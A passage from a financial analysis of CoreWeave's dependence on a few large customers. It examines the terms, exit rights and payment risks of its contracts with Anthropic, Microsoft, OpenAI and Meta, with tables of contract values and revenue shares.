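| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
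| Volta | $10 billion | six years | $1.7 billion |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion | seven years | $1.7 billion |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion (reported) | five years (assumed) | $1.4 billion |

CoreWeave's contract is less than 1% of Anthropic's total commitments, though that comparison is slightly misleading because the total includes payments as late as 2045. A year of CoreWeave's fees at the full rate would be about 2% of what Anthropic owes in the twelve months from September 2026. That share would be about 6% if the contract were worth $21 billion, the amount that would have justified the whole rise in CoreWeave's shares on 10 April.

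The deal thus matters much more to CoreWeave than to Anthropic. $1.4 billion a year is minor for Anthropic but would be substantial for CoreWeave, whose revenue in mid-2026 was $2.58 billion a quarter. Anthropic has also built software that assigns each job to the supplier and type of chip that suit it best. Forlini reports that this took years of investment and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. The software would presumably make it easier for Anthropic to do without CoreWeave when the contract expires, which gives it leverage in negotiating a renewal.

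It is unclear whether Anthropic's prospectus mentions CoreWeave. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the 10 November version with that year's filings by Anthropic's suppliers, investors and landlords. Both sides name each other in only four of the eighteen relationships it covers (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX). An omission would not be strange, since Anthropic did not name Akamai despite committing $11.6 billion to it. Cape Fear Advisors finds that the companies tend to name each other where the supply contract is large.

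### How Anthropic can leave other suppliers

Anthropic's contracts differ greatly in how firmly they bind it. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. According to Sean, it can end its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Microsoft's contract is nearly as strict, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

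SpaceX's terms are much looser. When SpaceX disclosed the contract in May 2026, it ran until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice. There are now two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that either company could give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March 2027, so Anthropic could end both by the end of May 2027.

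This flexibility is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, and said that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg identified Anthropic as a customer that paid SpaceX almost the same amount that quarter. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Much of this is to come from Anthropic Direct, a programme under which Anthropic leases chips in data centres that partners build and run for it.

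Other exit rights depend on the supplier's progress. Anthropic could end $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, another AI cloud provider, if Lambda failed to secure a lease on its building by a set deadline. Lambda missed the deadline, according to nickpatience, so Anthropic can now terminate. Up to $44.6 billion committed to Nscale, also an AI cloud provider, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. In all, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly a quarter of the total, either carry termination rights for Anthropic or depend on conditions that the other side has yet to meet. Only $4.3 billion of that is due before October 2027.

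CoreWeave probably did not agree to a notice period as short as SpaceX's 90 days. It usually borrows against its customer contracts, and a contract that the customer could end in three months would be nearly worthless as collateral. SpaceX, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, borrows on its own credit. The lenders behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan charged a high rate even though the contracts averaged three years, so they are unlikely to have welcomed one that might last a single quarter. CoreWeave may have accepted a short notice period and paid for the chips in some other way, but that is not how it normally does business.

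A right to cancel undelivered capacity is much more likely. Anthropic obtained one from Microsoft, a far stronger company than CoreWeave, and had good reason to want the same from a supplier that depends on continual borrowing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers can't raise money. That could easily happen with CoreWeave, whose unsecured bonds yielded about 15% in mid-November, up from about 9.3% in April. If the contract includes a right to cancel, the later phases are less certain than the first, and the $6.8 billion is closer to an upper limit than to a guaranteed sum.

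These are inferences from Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers. Each supplier negotiated from a different position, and most signed after CoreWeave did in April. Those contracts do show that Anthropic negotiates for exit rights where it can get them, and that it was willing to pay heavily for flexibility when it needed capacity immediately.

### Anthropic's ability to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

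The prospectus also reports a much larger figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this loss to notes that convert into Anthropic shares. As the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record a larger liability and count the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, and Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

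Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, about nineteen times the reported value of the CoreWeave contract. Sean calculates that, with another $14.8 billion in unused credit, Anthropic could cover its commitments for the next twelve months 2.1 times over before receiving any money from its listing.

Anthropic then raised more by selling shares, which it priced at $83 on 18 November. The sale brought in about $81.3 billion, according to nickpatience, though some existing shareholders were due to sell alongside the company and keep their part of the proceeds. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26.0 billion of the shares at the offering price. Their investment makes Anthropic a safer customer for CoreWeave in the short run, but it also means that Anthropic's ability to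 pay depends partly on its suppliers' willingness to invest, which might fall if demand for AI weakened.

CoreWeave therefore has little reason to worry about being paid for the first year or two, but the later years are harder to judge. Anthropic's commitments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. To meet those commitments at the same ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

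Tripling over a few years is plausible for a company whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year. But growth has slowed, with revenue rising by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after a rise of $6.8 billion in the second. Anthropic's customers can also leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute commitments. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, and that Anthropic's remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized) were only about $10.8 billion in June.

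According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that he plans for this danger by checking that the company could meet its obligations in a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of outcomes. Those obligations have grown a great deal since then. They would shrink somewhat if suppliers such as Lambda and Nscale failed to deliver, since Anthropic would not have to pay them. If CoreWeave's contract started in late 2026 and ran for five years, CoreWeave would collect most of its fees after September 2027, when Anthropic's other bills are also much larger.

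## Microsoft: the customer that supplied two-thirds of revenue

Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's $5.13 billion of revenue in 2025, or about $3.4 billion, and no other customer reached 10%. At its reported value, Anthropic's contract would bring CoreWeave about $1.4 billion a year.

This dependence built up quickly. When CoreWeave listed, it disclosed that its largest customer in 2022, which it did not name, had supplied 16% of revenue. Microsoft signed a master services agreement in February 2023 and was the largest customer by the end of that year. The percentages in the table come from CoreWeave's prospectus and annual report, and the 2022 revenue figure comes from Activant Capital, an investment firm.

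| Year | CoreWeave's revenue | Largest customer | Its share | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15.8 million | not named | 16% | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | $229 million | Microsoft | 35% | $80 million |
| 2024 | $1.92 billion | Microsoft | 62% | $1.19 billion |
| 2025 | $5.13 billion | Microsoft | 67% | $3.44 billion |

CoreWeave became more dependent on Microsoft even as it won new customers. Its other customers' combined spending rose elevenfold, from about $150 million in 2023 to $1.7 billion in 2025. But Microsoft's spending rose more than fortyfold over the same period, and Microsoft accounted for 70% of the revenue that CoreWeave added in 2025.

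Microsoft also accounted for 68% of CoreWeave's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025. Those bills had grown by $2.7 billion during the year, so Microsoft must have owed at least $1.9 billion. CoreWeave held $3.1 billion in unrestricted cash at the time.

### Why Microsoft rented

Microsoft runs Azure, one of the largest cloud businesses, and CoreWeave lists it as a competitor. Microsoft rented Nvidia chips from CoreWeave because it was short of them and CoreWeave could supply them sooner than Microsoft could install enough of its own. Activant Capital dates the shortage on Azure to mid-2023, and Sacra's *Microsoft buys GPUs from CoreWeave* attributes it to demand from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had become popular a few months earlier.

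Renting also limited Microsoft's commitment, because CoreWeave keeps the ageing chips when a contract expires. Microsoft presumably paid for that convenience. CoreWeave's first contract-backed loan, from July 2023, cost CoreWeave an effective 15% a year, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. Microsoft can borrow far more cheaply. Renting from a company with such expensive debt makes sense when chips are scarce or when a buyer doubts that it will need them for long, but much less sense for capacity that Microsoft expects to need for a decade and has time to build.

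Neither company appears to have published how much of this capacity served OpenAI's models, but it was probably a large part. The Financial Times (2025) reported that Microsoft used the capacity to scale up models such as ChatGPT. In a video for investors before the listing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called CoreWeave "one of our earliest and largest compute partners" and said it had helped create some of OpenAI's best-known models, according to Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025). OpenAI had signed its first direct contract with CoreWeave only that month, so most of the CoreWeave capacity it had used before then must have come through Microsoft.

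Microsoft's own accounts allow a very rough estimate of OpenAI's indirect share of CoreWeave's revenue. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. If OpenAI used the same proportion of the chips that Microsoft rented from CoreWeave, it accounted for about $2.4 billion of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, or 47% of the total. The two periods overlap by only six months. OpenAI's payments also cover more than computing power, but the 70% leaves out Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to its own customers, which also need chips.

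### The agreements Microsoft reportedly dropped

In March 2025, the week CoreWeave filed to list its shares, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from some of its agreements with CoreWeave over delivery problems and missed deadlines. According to Tech Monitor, the newspaper cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, one of whom said the problems had affected Microsoft's trust in CoreWeave. Microsoft kept other contracts worth billions of dollars. Digital Watch's *Microsoft drops parts of CoreWeave partnership* adds that the decision was reportedly unrelated to Microsoft's wider data centre plans.

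CoreWeave denied the report. "There have been no contract cancellations or walking away from commitments," a spokesperson told Reuters, according to BusinessWorld's *AI firm CoreWeave denies contract cancellations with Microsoft*.

Two weeks later Semafor reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional capacity, and that OpenAI had bought it instead. CoreWeave and Microsoft declined to comment.

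These accounts can be reconciled. Declining an option does not cancel a contract, so CoreWeave's denial could be literally true, and late deliveries under existing contracts would be a good reason for Microsoft not to order more. Microsoft may also have used a contractual right to refuse capacity that arrived late. CoreWeave was about to sell shares to the public and would have risked lawsuits by issuing a plainly false denial, so a carefully worded one seems more likely.

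Microsoft's spending with CoreWeave nearly tripled that year, despite any agreements it dropped. It probably also signed a new contract. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management announced a sixth contract with an unnamed "leading hyperscaler". Capital Brief's *Microsoft withdraws some CoreWeave agreements ahead of US$35b IPO* had reported five Microsoft contracts in March, and CoreWeave mentioned Meta separately on the call, which suggests that Meta was not the unnamed customer.

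The reports still came at a bad time for CoreWeave. It had hoped to raise $4 billion from its listing, according to Capital Brief, but the offering came to $1.5 billion. Investors were already nervous that spending on AI might fall, so Microsoft was at most one cause of the shortfall.

### One customer or two

The declined option shows that counting Microsoft and OpenAI separately can be misleading. CoreWeave started 2025 with a backlog of about $15 billion, 85% of it from one customer. CoreWeave did not name the customer in its annual letter to shareholders, but it was almost certainly Microsoft. The table adds OpenAI's $11.9 billion contract to that backlog and compares the result with what the backlog would have looked like if Microsoft had bought the same capacity.

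| Share of backlog | If Microsoft had bought the capacity | With OpenAI as the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 92% | 48% |
| OpenAI | none | 44% |
| All others | 8% | 8% |

Microsoft's share falls by almost half, but this may be less of an improvement than it looks, because CoreWeave would supply the same amount of computing in both cases and OpenAI might well have been the user in both.

Microsoft and OpenAI are separate credit risks for CoreWeave, because Microsoft owes its take-or-pay fees even if OpenAI stops using the chips. The switch from Microsoft to OpenAI therefore increased the risk that CoreWeave won't be paid for its backlog, since it replaced one of the world's richest companies with a private AI laboratory that has no credit rating.

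Microsoft and OpenAI look more like one customer when contracts come up for renewal, because both would need less capacity if demand for ChatGPT stalled.

Microsoft had also invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and it received a 27% stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor argued that OpenAI was therefore paying CoreWeave largely with Microsoft's money. That was a fair description in March 2025, but it fits less well now, because OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, far more than the $13 billion. Microsoft now gets most of its AI revenue from OpenAI, and its need for rented chips also depends on OpenAI.

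This overlap may shrink. OpenAI moved much of its training to Oracle and Crusoe in 2025, according to The Decoder. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud provider since April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, so it will still need chips to run them for its own customers. But if OpenAI gets more of its computing elsewhere, Microsoft will have one less reason to renew with CoreWeave.

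It therefore seems reasonable to count them as two customers when judging whether CoreWeave can make its loan payments over the next couple of years. For 2029, a cautious lender would assume much of the demand from both depends on OpenAI's success.

### When the contracts end

CoreWeave has not published an expiry date for each Microsoft contract. Press reports from March 2025 said Microsoft would spend more than $10 billion by 2030, and Lockwood gives the same end date. CoreWeave's contracts generally last one to six years, so some of the earliest may already have ended.

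Most of Microsoft's contracts with CoreWeave probably expire between 2028 and 2030, judging by when CoreWeave's loans mature. A contract-backed loan from July 2023 matures in March 2028, and a much larger one from May 2024 matures in August 2030. Microsoft was by far the largest customer at the time of the second loan and was becoming so at the time of the first, so its contracts probably support much of this debt. Lenders usually want to be repaid by the time the customer stops paying.

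The backlog suggests a similar date. If Microsoft accounted for 85% of the $15 billion backlog at the start of 2025, it had committed to about $12.8 billion. CoreWeave earned $3.4 billion from Microsoft that year, which would leave $9.4 billion, or 14% of the backlog at the end of 2025. At the 2025 rate, CoreWeave would earn the remainder by late 2028. The sixth contract would make that date later, but its value is unknown.

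Neither company appears to have announced a renewal in 2026. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in May that customers whose first contracts had expired were coming back to renew and to buy more, according to MarketBeat. He also said that CoreWeave was selling H100s, Nvidia chips that were new in 2023, at higher prices than when they first came out. In August, on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he said prices across its products had risen about 25% the month before.

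If those statements are right, CoreWeave could have replaced Microsoft fairly easily in the summer of 2026, perhaps at a higher price. The statements are weaker evidence about 2028, when the chips CoreWeave installed for Microsoft in 2023 will be five years old and Microsoft will have had five years to build its own capacity.

### What CoreWeave concedes

American companies must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. Lawyers draft these passages to protect the company, so they tend to list many possible risks. CoreWeave's passage on customers is more specific than most. After giving Microsoft's share of revenue as 67%, the company states that "customer concentration with a limited number of top customers is likely to continue" because its contracts are long-term.

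CoreWeave made this admission in the same document in which it told shareholders that it had diversified "significantly". Its long contracts reassure lenders, but they also fix the customer mix for years, so CoreWeave can quickly reduce Microsoft's share of revenue only by delivering capacity to other customers, the largest of which are OpenAI and Meta.

In its March 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave warned that a fall in demand from Microsoft would hurt it. A year later it extended the warning to all its top customers and added that "the perception of negative changes in demand" or an alleged failure to meet a contract's requirements could do the same harm. By then it had faced the dispute over Microsoft's agreements, a publicly announced data-centre delay and a shareholder lawsuit.

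CoreWeave also gave a new reason it might lose revenue from a large customer: it might fail to raise the money to build what it had promised. Lenders' doubts about CoreWeave's customers could therefore be self-fulfilling, because customers may leave if CoreWeave can't borrow enough to deliver on time.

### Losing half of Microsoft's revenue

If CoreWeave had lost half of Microsoft's business at the start of 2025 and found no other customer for the chips, its revenue would have been $1.72 billion, or a third, lower. Most of its costs would have stayed the same, since it would still have owed rent and interest. The table leaves out depreciation and share-based pay, which used no cash that year.

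| | 2025 as reported | Without half of Microsoft's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.13 billion | $3.41 billion |
| Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay | $3.04 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Net interest expense | $1.23 billion | $1.23 billion |
| Left to repay debt | $1.81 billion | $0.09 billion |

CoreWeave's pre-tax loss would have been about $2.9 billion instead of $1.2 billion, though it would still just have covered its interest. Idle chips use little electricity, which might have saved another $100 million or so, but CoreWeave also repaid $3.4 billion of debt in 2025. Even with all of Microsoft's revenue, its earnings covered only about half of those repayments, and it relied on new loans and customers' prepayments for much of its cash. Lenders would have been much less willing to lend to it with the larger loss.

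At the reported value, Anthropic's contract would replace about four-fifths of the lost revenue once CoreWeave had delivered all the capacity. But the contract would help much less if CoreWeave had to buy new equipment for Anthropic, because the chips Microsoft had stopped using would still earn nothing.

The example describes a mid-contract loss, which take-or-pay terms make unlikely as long as CoreWeave delivers. If Microsoft left when its contracts expired, CoreWeave would already have repaid most of the debt on those chips. It had reduced the 2023 loan to $1.6 billion by the end of 2025. CoreWeave would still owe rent on data-centre leases that outlast the contracts.

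## OpenAI: from $11.9 billion to $22.4 billion

OpenAI signed three contracts with CoreWeave in 2025, worth up to $22.4 billion in total. The first reportedly covered capacity that Microsoft had turned down. The yearly averages in the table assume even payments. They also assume a five-year term for the September contract, because CoreWeave did not announce when it ends.

| Announced | Maximum value | Runs until | Stated purpose | Shares for OpenAI | Average per year |
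|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | $11.9 billion | October 2030 | training models and serving users | $350 million | $2.4 billion |
| 14–15 May 2025 | $4.0 billion | April 2029 | additional cloud capacity | none announced | $1.0 billion |
| 25 September 2025 | $6.5 billion | not announced | training next-generation models | none announced | $1.3 billion |

### Terms, dates and shares

CoreWeave (2025) said the March contract would provide dedicated capacity for training OpenAI's models and delivering them to hundreds of millions of users. BusinessWorld's *CoreWeave inks $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2025) reports a five-year term. According to CoreWeave's prospectus, either side can end the contract for cause. The prospectus mentions no right to end it without cause.

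CoreWeave also had to set up a separate subsidiary by 14 March, in a form satisfactory to OpenAI, to hold the equipment and borrow against the contract. Lenders like this arrangement, and it probably also protects OpenAI, because CoreWeave's other creditors can't easily claim the chips OpenAI is using.

CoreWeave was less open about the May contract at first. On its earnings call on 14 May, it described the customer only as an enterprise AI company, but a filing the next day named OpenAI, according to Ludlow (2025) in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*. CoreWeave's shares fell at the opening that morning but were up 3% after the filing, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave rallies as details of OpenAI deal emerge*.

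CoreWeave announced the $6.5 billion contract on 25 September 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025), though some later accounts date it to 2026. The company's backlog for that quarter already reflected new OpenAI business. *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025) attributes the quarter's increase to OpenAI, Meta and the French start-up Poolside.

CoreWeave did not say when OpenAI would start paying under any of the three contracts, since fees depend on delivery. The March contract's five-year term ends in October 2030, which suggests that CoreWeave planned to deliver the first capacity around October 2025. OpenAI accounted for less than a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or under $513 million, so it can't have paid the full rate for long that year.

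Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, reports that one of CoreWeave's contract-backed loans names OpenAI. This appears to be the $2.6 billion loan of July 2025, whose last instalment is due two months before the March contract ends. Repayments began in April 2026, so the lenders presumably expected OpenAI to be paying fees by then.

At full delivery, the three contracts would bring in about $1.17 billion a quarter. Sean reports that CoreWeave's largest customer, unnamed, supplied 30% of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, so OpenAI supplied no more than that. If OpenAI had been paying the full $1.17 billion, CoreWeave's revenue would have been at least $3.9 billion, compared with $2.58 billion the quarter before. CoreWeave had therefore probably not yet delivered all the capacity OpenAI had contracted for.

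The March contract is the only one for which CoreWeave announced a share issue. When it listed, CoreWeave gave OpenAI 8.75 million shares, just under 2% of the company, and received no cash for them. At the listing price of $40, they were worth $350 million, equivalent to a 3% discount on the contract. The prospectus seems to treat the shares as a discount, since it puts future revenue from the contract at up to $11.55 billion, $350 million less than OpenAI had committed to pay.

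The discount soon looked larger as CoreWeave's share price rose. OpenAI had agreed not to sell its shares for up to 180 days, a period that ended in late September 2025. At the end of that month, the shares stood at $137 and OpenAI's stake was worth about $1.2 billion, a tenth of the contract's maximum value. At the October 2026 price of about $62, the same shares would have been worth about $540 million.

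### A second large customer before the listing

CoreWeave filed to go public on 3 March 2025. Fortune called it a warning sign that two customers had supplied 77% of its 2024 revenue. Microsoft supplied 62%, so the other customer supplied 15%, or about $290 million.

The OpenAI contract followed a week later. It averaged $2.4 billion a year, eight times what CoreWeave's second-largest customer had paid in 2024 and more than CoreWeave's entire revenue that year. CoreWeave could now tell investors, on the second page of its prospectus, that Microsoft would account for less than half of its contracted future revenue. This mattered because the Financial Times had reported that month that Microsoft was dropping some of its agreements with CoreWeave. Without OpenAI, the value of the shares would have depended mostly on Microsoft continuing to rent from the company.

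Even with the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave priced its IPO at $40 a share, below the $47 to $55 it had hoped for, and sold 11.5 million fewer shares than planned, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave prices downsized IPO at $40* (2025). Nvidia reportedly bought $250 million of the $1.5 billion offering. The sale might have gone worse without the OpenAI contract.

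One reason may be that the OpenAI contracts made CoreWeave less vulnerable to a single customer leaving but more vulnerable to a customer being unable to pay. Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, and about twelve days of that profit would have covered everything it paid CoreWeave in 2025. OpenAI was losing money and paid its suppliers partly with investors' money.

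*Primary documents*, a collection of annotated company filings, quotes the risk warning in which CoreWeave gives OpenAI as its example of a private customer that might become insolvent.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that one CoreWeave loan covers 90% of equipment costs for one class of contract and 75% for the next. The first class is reportedly Microsoft's and the second OpenAI's. If so, CoreWeave, which spends tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment, would have to fund $100 million of every $1 billion itself when the customer is Microsoft and $250 million when it is OpenAI.

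One loan names OpenAI in its cash trap, a clause that keeps surplus cash in the borrowing subsidiary instead of passing it to the parent company. Trouble at OpenAI would presumably trigger the clause. The parent could then stop receiving the surplus from the contract even while OpenAI was still paying its fees.

### OpenAI's income and its bills

OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September 2026 was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (2026). This was about $20 billion below the figure in earlier reports, which included the full value of sales through partners (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The correction doesn't mean OpenAI lost any business, but the lower figure is the better guide to what it can pay, because OpenAI can't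 spend its partners' share.

The lack of growth since then is more worrying. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections. Two flat months prove little by themselves, but a pause matters more to OpenAI than to most companies because it signed its computing contracts expecting very fast growth.

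The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion. Revenue covered 48% of these costs, and OpenAI had to cover the rest with cash it had raised or borrowed.

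The full cost of CoreWeave's contracts, about $4.7 billion a year, is 9% of OpenAI's annualised revenue and less than 6% of its costs at the third-quarter rate. If OpenAI stopped paying CoreWeave altogether, its quarterly loss would still be almost $10 billion.

OpenAI's other commitments are far larger. In November 2025, Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, three and a half times OpenAI's annualised revenue a year later. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, or around $120 billion a year. The yearly value of CoreWeave's contracts is less than 4% of either average.

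If OpenAI ran into trouble, then, CoreWeave's fees would not be the cause, and CoreWeave would be one of many suppliers waiting to be paid. It may be better placed than some of them, because a company short of cash would first try to cancel or postpone data centres that its suppliers haven't built yet, and CoreWeave should have delivered much of its capacity by the end of 2026. But CoreWeave presented the September contract as capacity for training new models, which costs money long before it earns any. OpenAI could cut back on training without losing today's customers, so it might be keener to renegotiate that contract than one for chips that run ChatGPT.

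### If OpenAI could not pay

Critics regard OpenAI as the least creditworthy of CoreWeave's large customers, and they seem to be right. Poolside may be riskier, but OpenAI's commitments are on the scale of those from Microsoft and Meta, which are both very profitable. Investors also seem to link CoreWeave's prospects to OpenAI's revenue. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that AI shares fell in October when the lower revenue figure came out. In December, Scott (2026), in *OpenAI Revenue Stall Triggers Chain Reaction That Hammers Applied Digital*, blamed the news of flat revenue for a fall in CoreWeave's shares.

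The take-or-pay terms protect CoreWeave well if OpenAI is unwilling to pay, but much less if it is unable to, because an American company in bankruptcy can usually drop contracts it no longer wants. CoreWeave would then have a claim for its losses, but it would probably have to share OpenAI's remaining assets with other creditors.

Any prepayment would reduce the loss. If OpenAI prepaid the usual 15% to 25%, CoreWeave received $3.4 billion to $5.6 billion early, though this protection shrinks over the contract. But OpenAI may not have prepaid at all. According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave said customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026.

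A struggling OpenAI would probably ask for lower fees or more time rather than file for bankruptcy, and CoreWeave would find it hard to refuse so large a customer. A 25% fee cut would cost CoreWeave about $1.2 billion a year, as much as its net interest bill in 2025. Its loan payments might not fall to match. Cape Fear Advisors found that one loan's repayment schedule stays the same when the customer contract backing the loan weakens.

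The second defence is that CoreWeave could rent the chips to someone else. Intrator called demand "relentless" in November 2025, and by the following summer CoreWeave was reporting higher prices even for old chips. If all of OpenAI's capacity stood idle for six months and CoreWeave then re-let it for 20% less, CoreWeave would lose about $2.3 billion in the first half-year and $940 million a year after that. This would be painful for a company with so much debt, but the loss would be much less than the whole $22.4 billion.

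How well this works depends on why OpenAI stopped paying. If its customers had gone to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more chips and might take over OpenAI's within weeks. If businesses had decided that AI wasn't worth the money, every AI laboratory would be cutting back, and CoreWeave would have to re-let the chips in a falling market. The figures for late 2026 look more like lost market share. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn, but Anthropic's had grown by almost half in the third quarter, and Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity.

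OpenAI has so far been able to raise very large sums. In March 2026 it announced a funding round of $122 billion, though investors did not have to pay all of it at once. At the third-quarter rate of loss, that would last a little under three years, until about the end of 2028, and spending on equipment would use it up sooner. The March 2025 contract runs until October 2030, so OpenAI will have to reduce its losses or raise much more money while it still owes CoreWeave money.

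OpenAI could raise the cash through a stock market listing, as Anthropic did in November. But Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), which quotes The Guardian, notes that the missed targets put OpenAI under more pressure before a possible listing. Investors are most willing to fund a company's losses when its revenue is growing quickly, so OpenAI could find it harder to raise money when it needs more.

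Failure to pay in 2027 therefore seems unlikely. Payment from 2028 to 2030 is much less certain, and CoreWeave will still be repaying its loans then.

### The March 2025 contract and Anthropic's

The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude* presents the Anthropic agreement as a way for CoreWeave to rely less on Microsoft. OpenAI's March 2025 contract had served the same purpose on a much larger scale.

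| | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | up to $11.9 billion | $6.8 billion (reported) |
| End date | October 2030 | not published |
| Right to terminate | for cause | not published |
| Shares from CoreWeave | $350 million | none announced |
| Value compared with CoreWeave's existing contracted business | 79% | about 8% |

CoreWeave probably disclosed more about OpenAI because it had to. It was about to sell shares to the public, and the contract was worth almost four-fifths as much as all its other contracted business. By April 2026 the backlog was about $88 billion, so CoreWeave could treat a $6.8 billion contract as fairly routine.

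OpenAI's contract also reduced Microsoft's share of contracted future revenue to below half, whereas a $6.8 billion contract would only reduce a customer's share of CoreWeave's April 2026 backlog from 35% to about 32%. But Anthropic looks like the safer debtor, because in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's and its operating loss was about a twentieth of the size.

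## Meta: $35 billion in two contracts

Meta has committed to pay CoreWeave more than OpenAI and Anthropic have combined, and it is much less likely to default than either. Nearly all of the money comes from two orders, announced in September 2025 and April 2026.

### The two orders

Both orders fall under a December 2023 master services agreement, so Meta had been a customer for almost two years before the first order. Intrator said Meta "loved our infrastructure in earlier contracts and came back for more", according to Datamation's *Meta Strikes $14.2B AI Infrastructure Deal with CoreWeave* (2025).

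| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 September 2025 | 9 April 2026 (signed 31 March) |
| Value | up to about $14.2 billion | about $21 billion |
| Runs until | December 2031 | 20 December 2032, with part ending on 10 April 2032 |
| Nvidia chips | GB300 systems | include some of the first Vera Rubin systems |
| Average per year | $2.3 billion | $3.5 billion |

The averages assume even payments, starting at the announcement for the first order and in January 2027 for the second. Fortune (2026) reports that the second order starts in 2027. CoreWeave (2026) said that the new capacity would be spread over several sites and that Meta would use it for inference. The exact delivery dates and prices are in the order forms, which the companies keep confidential.

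The $21 billion includes an option on extra capacity that Meta already held under an earlier order and had now exercised, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). CoreWeave did not give the option's value, but a loan it signed the day before allows a rough estimate. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion back the loan, and the September order accounts for only $14.2 billion of that. If the option makes up the difference, it was worth about $5 billion, which leaves about $16 billion for newly ordered capacity. The loan matures ten days before the option's capacity expires, which is consistent with this estimate, but Meta's older orders could also explain the difference.

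Investors who saw the $19 billion figure in March could have guessed that Meta would spend more. This may be one reason CoreWeave's shares rose only 3.5% when it announced the second order.

### What the Meta order adds to the Anthropic news

Anthropic's agreement, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, came out a day after Meta's. It gave CoreWeave a new customer, and much of the coverage treated it as a sign that the company was spreading its risk. But about three-quarters of the new business from the two agreements came from Meta, an existing customer whose two orders were worth about two-fifths of CoreWeave's backlog that week.

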